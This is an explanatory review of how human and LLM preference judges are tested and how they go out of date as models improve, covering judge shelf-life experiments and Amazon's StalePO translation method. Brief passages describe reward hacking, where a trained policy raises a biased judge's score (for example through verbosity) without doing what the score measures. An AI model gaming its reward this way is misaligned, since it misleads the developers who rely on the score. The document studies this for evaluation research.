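# Keeping human preference judges current as AI models improve

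## What a preference judge is and how it is tested

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need to know which answers people prefer. A program can't grade an explanation of inflation or a draft letter against an answer key, as it can a multiple-choice question, so developers use preference judges. These are people or models that pick the better of two answers, or score a single answer, to estimate what people want.

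The models these judges grade keep improving. Suppose a company built a judge in 2024 from people's choices between its model's answers, and in 2026 wants to use the same judge to grade a much stronger model. For several reasons, the judge may no longer be a good guide to what people want.

### Three kinds of judge

Human annotators are the original preference judges. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Many annotation forms offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the result to a plain choice before training on it, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both can be wrong. A label on two weak answers therefore doesn't show how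 either would compare with a third, stronger one.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, which is the main reason for using models as judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimated that human experts would need about 100 days and $82,000 to repeat its consistency checks on 650 questions with six candidate answers each.

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give an answer a numerical score. Developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. To connect scores with human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

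P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0. The sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that a person picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

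To train the reward model, a program computes a penalty for each label, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself and is not directly comparable with a score from another reward model.

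An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned (trained further) to grade answers in words or scores. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their prompt contains the question, two answers and a list of qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The judge is told to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie.

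An LLM judge can also score each answer separately, but these scores do not always match its choices in side-by-side comparisons. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) warns that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not pick the first when it sees them together. To make grading more systematic, developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria that are often weighted. The rubric in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) has five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth), each scored from 1 to 5.

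### Ranking models and training them

One of the two main uses of preference judges is to rank finished models. Evaluators collect verdicts on many pairs of answers and compute how often each model wins. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. LLM judges do the same job faster and more cheaply than people.

The other use is to supply the training signal. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, a judge scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models have traditionally done this scoring, but according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now also use LLM judges for it, and to filter machine-written training data.

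A judge can be good enough for ranking models but a poor training signal. If its bias affects every model equally, the ranking may not change. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges with much lower agreement with people produced almost the same rankings. Bias matters more in training, because training pushes the policy toward anything that raises the score. Training with a judge that overrates long answers will produce a long-winded policy. This is reward hacking, which means raising the judge's score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

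Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery, and kept the rest as similar as they could. The preference models they tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the resulting pairs.

### Agreement with human labels

The simplest test of a judge is to count how often its verdict matches a human's. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%.

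Disagreement among people limits what we can learn from testing a judge against human labels. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another slightly under 80% of the time on 300 sampled pairs. A judge that matches individual human labels far more often than other people do may have learned the majority view or something peculiar to that set of labels.

Agreement also depends on how close the paired answers are in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models being compared were similar in strength, and close to 100% when one was far better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* attributes most of judges' self-contradiction to close pairs, where even a well-calibrated judge will often waver. So a judge's agreement rate can fall simply because the answers in the test have become more alike in quality.

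### Correcting for chance

Some agreement is luck. On pairs with no ties, a coin toss matches the human label half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, removes this part:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

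*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both measures for 21 LLM judges. On JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is objectively correct, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o matched the labels 66.7% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the corrected score is (0.667 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.33. Calculating chance agreement from the actual label frequencies gives 0.31, which means GPT-4o was less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

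Two judges with similar raw agreement can have quite different kappas. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 56% and 64%. Favouring the more common verdict can raise a judge's chance agreement, and kappa corrects for this. The test had only 100 samples, so the gap between the two judges may be partly noise.

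Kappa can also make raw agreement look worse than it is. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, and they attributed the gap to chance agreement. Chance cannot explain the whole gap, because their best judge had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51, whereas 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties.

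### Order and length

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, usually the one shown first. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing.

Consistent accuracy is a stricter measure that guards against position bias. The evaluator shows the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and gives credit only if the judge picks the better answer both times. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on consistent accuracy. One that always picks the first answer scores zero on consistent accuracy. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They pair one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, so that "better" has a definite meaning. This cleanly tests whether a judge can recognise a correct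 answer, but not whether it shares people's tastes.

Position bias used to be severe. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers from the same model in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict each time in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. By spring 2026 the problem had shrunk in many models but not in all. Norman and colleagues measured how much the first answer's win rate differed from 50%, and found a gap of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study when it graded the same items again, which shows that repeating a test does not expose a bias that is present every time.

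The evidence on length bias is less settled, and the results depend heavily on the method. Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers and found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik padded answers to about 2.8 times their original length, so that a tie was the right verdict, and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly preferred the longer ones. His design comes closer to isolating length, since the substance stays the same. He also found a larger bias toward formatting. Four of his five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, though two human annotators had only a slight preference.

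### Five things that can change

The company with the 2024 judge can run all of these tests and find that its judge has got worse, but it can't tell why from the tests alone. There are at least five possible causes.

- The answers may have changed. The 2026 model writes differently from the one the judge learned from, a difference known as response shift. Singh and colleagues study it by training judges on older models' answers and testing them on newer ones.
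- The old labels may have lost their worth. An answer that annotators preferred in 2024 may now be worse, on most dimensions, than what the new model writes unprompted; *StalePO* (2026), a paper on machine translation, calls such preference data stale.
- People's standards may have moved, so that the same annotators would now choose differently between the same two answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks for this preference drift by putting the same moral choices to people in several sessions.
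- The new model may be more capable than the judge and make mistakes that the judge cannot spot. On JudgeBench, where a verdict depends on recognising the correct answer, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.31 compares with 0.875 for Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 4.6.
- The judge itself may have changed, because the company replaced it or a supplier updated it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) likens this to changing a measuring instrument, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a newer release is not reliably a more accurate judge.

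Each possibility needs a different check. If the company scores its 2024 answers again and the scores differ from the originals by more than they do between repeated runs, the judge has changed. If people relabel the 2024 pairs and choose differently, either their standards have changed or the original labels were noisy. To find out whether the old labels are stale, the company can ask people to compare the answers preferred in 2024 with the new model's answers.

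If the judge and the annotators both give the same verdicts as before on the old pairs, the problem is in the new answers. They may be unfamiliar to the judge, too difficult for it, or closer together in quality than the old ones. The company can collect human labels on the new answers to measure how often the judge disagrees with people. Those labels cannot establish whether the answers are too difficult, because the annotators may miss the same mistakes as the judge. To find that out, the company needs questions with known answers or experts with time to check the work.

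## Judges trained on answers from older models

Response shift is one possible reason a judge still agrees with people about old answers but not about new ones. Singh and colleagues measured it by training one copy of a judge on answers from weaker, mostly older models and another on answers from stronger ones, then testing both copies on both kinds of answer.

Singh and colleagues describe a judge's input with two distributions. The question distribution, Q, covers the topics and difficulty of the questions. The response distribution, R, covers the style, abilities and quirks of the models that answer them. A judge that compares two answers receives one draw from Q and two from R, written as Q × R × R. In a maths tutoring service, Q changes when users move from school algebra to olympiad problems, and R changes when the company installs a new model. Singh and colleagues isolated response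 shift, which is a change in R, by keeping the questions the same.

### How the experiment worked

The questions came from two collections with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from fields such as law, business and psychology. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the four weak models got 17% to 26% of their attempts right, and the five strong models got 42% to 50%.

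The weak group includes Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B, and the strong group includes their successors, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) The groups stand in for older and newer models, but the researchers sorted the models by strength, and the release dates overlap slightly. Ministral 8B, in the weak group, came out a month after Qwen 2.5 7B, in the strong group.

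The correct and incorrect answers in each pair come from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by learning which model's style to favour. The researchers therefore had to drop any question a model always got right or always got wrong. They also kept only questions that appeared in both the weak and the strong set, so a difference between the sets can't come from one having harder questions. Each DeepScaleR training set had 70,000 pairs and each test set had 2,500.

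The judges are fine-tuned versions of three models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B from the French company Mistral. No judge trained on its own answers. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o wrote several explanations with verdicts, and the known answer showed which verdicts were right. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce the explanations that reach the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses one explanation with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, and trains the judge to make the first more likely relative to the second. A third method combines SFT and DPO.

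### Four measures of a judge's shelf life

The scores below are for Mistral 24B with DPO training, on DeepScaleR questions that were not in the training set. They are consistent accuracies, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Accuracy on weak models' answers (%) | Accuracy on strong models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.75 | 38.03 |
| Trained on weak answers | 68.56 | 65.36 |
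| Trained on strong answers | 66.30 | 69.73 |
| Trained on weak, then strong answers | 66.83 | 66.08 |

Singh and colleagues define four measures, each the difference between two accuracy scores. The score Acc_strong(J_weak) is the accuracy of a judge trained on weak answers when it evaluates strong ones.

- **FutureProof** is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves to new answers: Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 points.
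- **RefreshAdvantage** is the gain on new answers from training on new answers: Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) = 69.73 − 65.36 = 4.37 points.
- **BackCompatibility** is the change on old answers when the new judge replaces the old one: Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26 points.
- **CompatibilityShift** is the change in the new judge's accuracy when it moves to old answers: Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) = 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43 points.

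A company with this judge would gain about four points on its current model's answers by retraining, and lose about two if it also used the new judge to regrade its archive.

### Out-of-date training or harder answers

FutureProof was negative for every judge that Singh and colleagues trained, and they conclude that judges struggle with newer models' answers. But FutureProof compares scores on two different test sets, and strong models' answers may be harder to grade. The untrained judges' scores suggest that they are harder. Before judge training, Mistral 24B scored 2.72 points lower on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers. After training on weak models' answers, the gap was only about half a point wider, at 3.20 points.

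The same holds on average for the other judges. The table gives differences in percentage points on new DeepScaleR questions, calculated from the accuracies that Singh and colleagues report. For untrained judges, the FutureProof column shows the same difference, strong minus weak.

| Base model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | −3.03 | – | – |
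| | SFT | −4.15 | 0.30 | −1.94 |
| | DPO | −5.47 | 6.97 | 0.20 |
| | SFT+DPO | −3.18 | 3.98 | −0.87 |
| Ministral 8B | None | −4.67 | – | – |
| | SFT | −4.02 | 1.99 | −3.31 |
| | DPO | −1.55 | 4.29 | 0.74 |
| | SFT+DPO | −3.46 | 7.60 | 2.10 |
| Mistral 24B | None | −2.72 | – | – |
| | SFT | −0.92 | 1.13 | −1.64 |
| | DPO | −3.20 | 4.37 | −2.26 |
| | SFT+DPO | −6.20 | 5.93 | −2.89 |

The nine trained judges lost an average of 3.57 points on strong answers, and the three untrained ones lost 3.47. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six trained judges lost less than the same model had lost before training. The comparison is rough because the untrained judges scored not far above guessing and had less accuracy to lose. Still, FutureProof results alone are weak evidence that a judge's training has gone out of date.

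Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, suggest why strong models' answers might be harder to grade. They asked models that had not been trained as judges to accept or reject single answers. One of these, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen 3 32B. In their examples, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned from it consistently.

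Difficulty alone can't explain the results, though. The Mistral 24B judge trained on strong answers did better on them than on weak ones, so strong answers are hard mainly for judges not trained on them. RefreshAdvantage isolates the effect of training better than FutureProof does, because it compares two judges that grade the same answers and differ only in their training. It was positive for all nine DeepScaleR judges and all six MMLU-Pro judges, ranging from 1.3 to 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro.

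Another possible explanation is that strong models' answers are better training material for any judge, whatever it has to grade. If so, the retrained judge should also grade weak models' answers better. The DPO-trained Mistral 24B got worse at grading those, so the match between training and test answers clearly matters for this judge. Ministral 8B with SFT+DPO gained 7.60 points on strong answers and 2.10 on weak ones, so part of its gain probably comes from better training material.

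All three SFT gains could be noise. With 2,500 test pairs, an accuracy of about 67% has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of up to about 1.3 points. The 4.37-point gain is more than three times that.

In this experiment, retraining on newer answers also helped less than using a better training method or a larger model. On strong answers, the out-of-date Mistral 24B judge trained with DPO scored 65.36%, while the up-to-date version trained only with SFT scored 47.70%. The out-of-date 24B judge also beat the up-to-date Ministral 8B judge, which scored 59.15% with DPO.

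Singh and colleagues misstate a result that they use to argue that larger judges benefit more from fresh answers. They credit Mistral 24B with a 7.6-point gain under DPO, but their accuracy table shows a gain of 4.37 points. The 7.6-point gain belongs to Ministral 8B with SFT+DPO. Mistral 24B and Ministral 8B gained almost the same amount under DPO, and Llama 3.1 8B gained more than either. On MMLU-Pro, the 24B judge did gain more than Ministral under each recipe, but only by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

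The abstract also describes DPO-trained judges as consistently improving on older answers, but the table shows tiny gains for the two 8B judges and a loss of 2.26 points for Mistral 24B.

### Updating an old judge instead of replacing it

A company may prefer to update its existing judge rather than train a new one. Singh and colleagues tested this approach, which they call continual training, by taking the DPO judges trained on weak answers and training them further on strong ones. They made one pass through the strong answers, compared with three for a judge trained on strong answers from the start.

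FutureProof improved for all three judges. For Mistral 24B it rose from −3.20 to −0.75, mostly because the judge got worse at evaluating the old answers. Its accuracy on these weak answers fell by 1.73 points, from 68.56% to 66.83%, while its accuracy on strong answers rose by only 0.72 points, from 65.36% to 66.08%.

Ministral 8B's accuracy gap between old and new answers narrowed only because its accuracy on weak answers fell. Its accuracy on strong ones barely moved. Llama 3.1 8B was the only judge to improve on both, gaining 3.28 points on strong answers and 0.66 on weak ones. Because a narrower gap alone doesn't show that an update worked, a company should look at both accuracies.

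Singh and colleagues also report that continual training shrinks RefreshAdvantage to nearly zero for Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, and conclude that training a new judge would then add little. Their table doesn't support this. By their definition, the remaining advantage for Mistral 24B is the new judge's accuracy minus the updated judge's, or 69.73 − 66.08 = 3.65 points. It was 4.37 points before the update, so continual training closed only about a sixth of the gap.

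The paper's chart gives 0.7 for this judge, which matches the updated judge's 66.08 minus the old judge's 65.36, not the paper's definition. The other two judges' values fit the same subtraction. A result near zero on the chart therefore means that continual training added almost nothing on strong answers. Under the paper's definition, the remaining advantage is 4.31 points for Ministral 8B and 3.69 for Llama 3.1 8B.

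The reported updates used DPO with the β parameter set to 1.0, a cautious choice because a higher β keeps the judge closer to its starting point during training. With a β of 0.1, the value used to train the original judges, Mistral 24B fell to 62.37% on strong answers, three points below its score before it had trained on any of them.

Overfitting, in which the judge learns the particular training questions instead of a general skill, is a likely cause. At the lower β, Ministral 8B gained 4.9 points on strong answers to questions from its training set but lost 1.7 on strong answers to new questions. Continual training may work better with new questions or a longer run, but in this experiment it was a poor substitute for training a new judge.

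### New questions

Users' questions change along with the models that answer them. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on new questions with their accuracy on new answers to questions from the training set. The DPO-trained Mistral 24B judge for strong answers scored 79.12% on the training questions and 69.73% on new ones. This 9.39-point drop is more than twice what the same judge gained from fresh answers.

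Nearly all the judges did worse on new questions, and the drop was usually smaller with SFT than with DPO. Before training, Mistral 24B scored almost the same on both sets of questions, so the new ones were not noticeably harder for it. The cause must be something the judge learned about the training questions. It may have remembered their final answers, which would help it grade any later attempt at the same problem. The drop could be smaller for judges that assess taste, because a request for a draft letter has no single correct answer to remember.

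Testing a judge on familiar questions also makes retraining look more useful than it is. Mistral 24B gained 6.96 points from training on strong answers when tested on familiar questions, but 4.37 on new ones. A company that retrains its judge on new answers to old prompts, and tests it on those same prompts, will overestimate how well it grades answers to the questions users ask next.

### Fine-tuned judges outside their training

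The new questions in the DeepScaleR test were still olympiad maths, and the judge's task stayed the same. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuned judges further from their training. They ran each of four published judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, on the others' test sets, with GPT-4 for comparison.

On JudgeLM's own test, JudgeLM came close to GPT-4, with 82.4% accuracy against 84.2%, although GPT-4 had an advantage because it had also written the labels. PandaLM's test is a fairer comparison because people labelled it, and there JudgeLM scored 68.2% against GPT-4's 75.8%. On MT-Bench, which has two-turn conversations, JudgeLM scored 48.7% against GPT-4's 66.9%.

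The task format was part of the problem. Prometheus learned to score single answers, and when choosing between two answers on JudgeLM's test it was right only 24.6% of the time. Having it grade the two answers separately raised this to 54.2%. Auto-J, which trained on a mixture of human preference datasets, performed better when the test changed. It scored higher than PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, 72.2% to 69.0%, although it was also the larger model.

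Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one that looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. On its four adversarial sets, the fine-tuned judges picked the correct answer 17% to 47% of the time, worse than chance. GPT-4 picked it 64% to 77% of the time.

They argue that fine-tuning turns a general language model into a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa on the same data as a judge built from Vicuna 7B, a chatbot model about 20 times larger. On JudgeLM's test, DeBERTa scored 81.3% and the Vicuna judge 82.4%, so the larger model's general abilities had added very little. If the judge has mostly learned patterns in one dataset, it's not surprising that a change in the answers or questions would hurt it. But DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the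 items were too long for it.

The comparison with GPT-4 can't show how much damage fine-tuning did, because GPT-4 was far more capable to begin with. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they were built from, and most of the judges did better on its harder consistency tests. The 7B version of JudgeLRM improved, but the 3B version got worse. Although these tests measure consistency rather than accuracy, they suggest that fine-tuning often helps a small judge, even if the judge still isn't suited to general use. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also found most specialised judges too limited for general use.

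### Matters of taste, larger judges and later models

The main limitation of the shelf-life experiment is that every pair has a right answer, whereas people's preferences also depend on tone, length and what they find useful. A judge might still assess the correctness of newer models' answers accurately while becoming less accurate about these other qualities.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested each on all three. In most cases, the best model for a dataset was the one trained on it. That fits response shift, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and labelling methods, so the result can't show how much the differences in answers matter. To isolate response shift in matters of taste, researchers would need human labels on old and new models' answers to the same prompts.

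The judges were also small, at 8 or 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Norman and colleagues compared how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. Seven of them did so at least 1.5 times as often on the harder JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 40% less often. Small judges' trouble with harder answers may therefore be a poor predictor of how the best current judges would perform.

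The experiment covers only one step between generations, with models released at most nine months apart. It doesn't show how long a judge will remain useful or whether the loss grows with each new generation. The test answers also came from the same models as the training answers. Singh and colleagues did not test the judges on unfamiliar models of the same strength, so some of the apparent effect of newer models might occur with any change of model.

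As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with frontier models, but related work suggests the same conclusion. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to train other models. Judges trained on the current policy's answers produced better policies than either judges trained on other models' answers or untrained judges, including OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B. Comparing the resulting policies is closer to practical use than testing the judges' accuracy, though much of the work was again on maths and physics problems with known answers.

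Training a judge on one policy's answers can make it worse at grading other models' answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports this for a model that describes images. The reward model learned from pairs of the policy's own correct and incorrect answers, labelled by an automatic check. It became better at choosing among that policy's answers but less accurate on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark built from other models' answers. The same check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement, so the gain covers only the error of mentioning objects that are not in the picture.

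A company that trains a single policy might prefer this judge despite its lower benchmark score, but a company that ranks many models needs a judge that works on all of them and might reasonably reject this one.

Even accuracy on the right answers doesn't show which judge is best for training. In an experiment with 4B judges, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test was not the best one to train against. It also compared policies trained against fine-tuned and untrained judges by Elo rating, which is based on wins in paired comparisons. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy trained against the fine-tuned judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained against the untrained judge had reached 542 by the same point in training.

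The fall may have occurred because the policy's answers moved away from those the judge had learned to grade, or because of reward hacking. When the judges gave only a verdict, the fine-tuned judge kept its advantage throughout. A company that plans to train against a refreshed judge should therefore check the judge's accuracy before training and the policy at several points during training.

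## Human preference labels collected on a model since replaced

An outdated preference label can still be correct. For example, an annotator may have preferred response A to response B in 2024, while the company's new model writes response C, which is better than both. A is still better than B, but training the new model to write more like A could make the model worse.

This can happen without any response shift, because a reward model trained on the 2024 pair might correctly rank C above A and A above B. Stale labels do the most harm when a developer skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labels, because that training pushes the policy toward A.

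### Old corrections to machine translations

*StalePO* describes the problem at Amazon, where human editors correct machine translations and the company keeps both versions. Each pair works as a preference label, with the correction as the preferred translation. Amazon translates millions of text segments a month, so it can't afford to collect new corrections each time it upgrades a translation model.

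Editors fix the text in front of them instead of translating it again, so their corrections keep much of the old system's wording. The Amazon team measured this with the edit rate, roughly the share of words someone would have to change to turn one translation into another. It measures how similar the wording is, not how good the translation is. For Hindi, the edit rate averaged 0.43 between the corrections and the old system's output, and 0.52 between the corrections and the new model's output.

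The formal definition of stale preferences compares the correction with the new model's translation on a set of quality dimensions, K. Here x is the source text, y_w is the correction (the winning answer), y_b is the new model's own translation, and Q_k(x, y) is the quality of translation y on dimension k. The data are stale for the new model if, in a non-negligible share of examples, K has a small subset S such that:

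- Q_k(x, y_w) > Q_k(x, y_b) for every dimension k in S
- Q_k(x, y_w) < Q_k(x, y_b) for every dimension k outside S

Amazon checks seven dimensions. The scores below, out of 10, are invented.

| Dimension | Old system's output | Human correction | New model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verity (legal requirements) | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Design (markup intact) | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Terminology (approved terms) | 5 | 7 | 8 |
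| Locale convention (formats and units) | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Style (company style guide) | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Fluency | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The correction beats the old output on every dimension, so the label is right. But the correction beats the new model's output only on style, so S contains one dimension out of seven. If the new model learned to copy the correction exactly, it would gain 3 points on style and lose a total of 9 on the other six dimensions. Ideally it would learn only the style.

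The definition sets no threshold for "non-negligible" and doesn't allow for ties, although two translations will often both have correct markup. *StalePO* also doesn't report how the corrections scored, so it's unclear how many of them meet the definition.

### Why standard DPO can go wrong

Singh and colleagues used DPO to train judges, but developers more often use it to train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO gives each answer a score for how much training has changed the model's likelihood of writing it:

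r(y) = β × ln(P_now(y) / P_start(y))

P_start is the likelihood before training and P_now is the current one. With y_l as the losing answer, here the old system's output, training tries to reduce this loss:

DPO loss = −ln(sigmoid(r(y_w) − r(y_l)))

This is the same penalty that developers use to train reward models, with r in place of the reward model's score. Both scores start at 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. With β set to 1, here are three ways to reduce the loss to 0.13:

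| Change in likelihood | r(y_w), correction | r(y_l), old output | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rises, old output falls | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Both rise | +3 | +1 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Both fall | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0.13 |

The loss depends only on the gap, so DPO treats all three outcomes as equally good. But if both likelihoods rise as in the second row, the new model becomes about 20 times as likely to write the correction, even though its own translation was better.

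D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues had already raised this concern about chatbots in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). They wanted to train Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of model-written answers with labels from GPT-4. About 80% of the winning answers came from models that ranked below Llama 3 8B Instruct on Chatbot Arena.

Lambert explains that, in practice, DPO often lowers the likelihood of both answers. This avoids copying the correction, but the probability taken from the pair has to go to other answers, and the loss doesn't steer it toward good ones. The new model's own translation isn't part of the pair, so the loss doesn't keep it from becoming less likely either.

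### The three parts of StalePO

Amazon's alternative training method, also called StalePO, starts with downward pressure on both answers, which it takes from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues:

downward loss = sigmoid(r(y_w)) − sigmoid(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

The first term raises the loss as the correction becomes more likely, and the second lowers it as the gap between the two answers' likelihoods widens. In the table's three cases, the loss is −0.15, 0.07 and −0.61. Training therefore favours the third case, in which both likelihoods fall and the old output's falls further.

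Downward pressure helps only when the answers are old or weak. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested it with MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. On the UltraFeedback answers, it raised Llama's score by up to 2.70 points, compared with 1.10 for DPO, but the two methods were only half a point apart on a second version of the test. When the winning answers were better than Llama's own, downward pressure lowered the score by at least 1.05 points, while a variant of the method that pushed the winning answers up raised it by up to 7.65.

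The second part of StalePO is an anchor to the new model's own translation:

anchor penalty = max(0, ln(P_start(y_b) / P_now(y_b)))

If training halves the likelihood of that translation, the penalty is 0.69. If the likelihood stays the same or rises, the penalty is zero.

The third part constrains individual tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model writes one at a time. The likelihood of a whole answer can hide large changes, because a rise at one token can cancel a fall at another. StalePO therefore adds a term to each answer's score that measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved at every position. This measure, KL divergence, is never negative, so the changes can't cancel. Training pushes the scores down, which discourages large shifts at any one position. This suits translation, where a style correction may change only two words of a sentence.

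### Results for Hindi and Turkish

The Amazon team used StalePO to train OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on about 24,000 old corrections for English to Hindi and 10,000 for English to Turkish. An LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded 5,000 translations in each language pass or fail on each dimension. The table shows the change in Hindi pass rates, in percentage points.

| Training method | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
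|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the corrections (SFT) | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with token-level constraint | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO with anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Downward pressure only | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Downward pressure and anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three parts) | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

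For Turkish, the share of translations that passed every check rose 4.6 points with StalePO and again barely changed with DPO. Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points.

Amazon doesn't publish the pass rates themselves, so the 14.9 points could be a rise from 20% to 35% or from 80% to 95%. The results also come from a single training run, and another might give a somewhat different figure.

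*StalePO* says all three parts are needed together, but downward pressure and the anchor produced half the gain without the token-level constraint. DPO learned little from the old corrections, but it didn't do the damage its loss allows. All the methods used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so DPO might have done better with a different one.

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points when judged by Claude and by 3.5 when judged by the translators, who mostly found minor cases of untranslated text. The drop may be a side effect of the style training. Amazon's style guide calls for conversational Hindi, which can mean writing the English word "enter" in Hindi script instead of using a formal Hindi verb, and the model seems to have done this too much.

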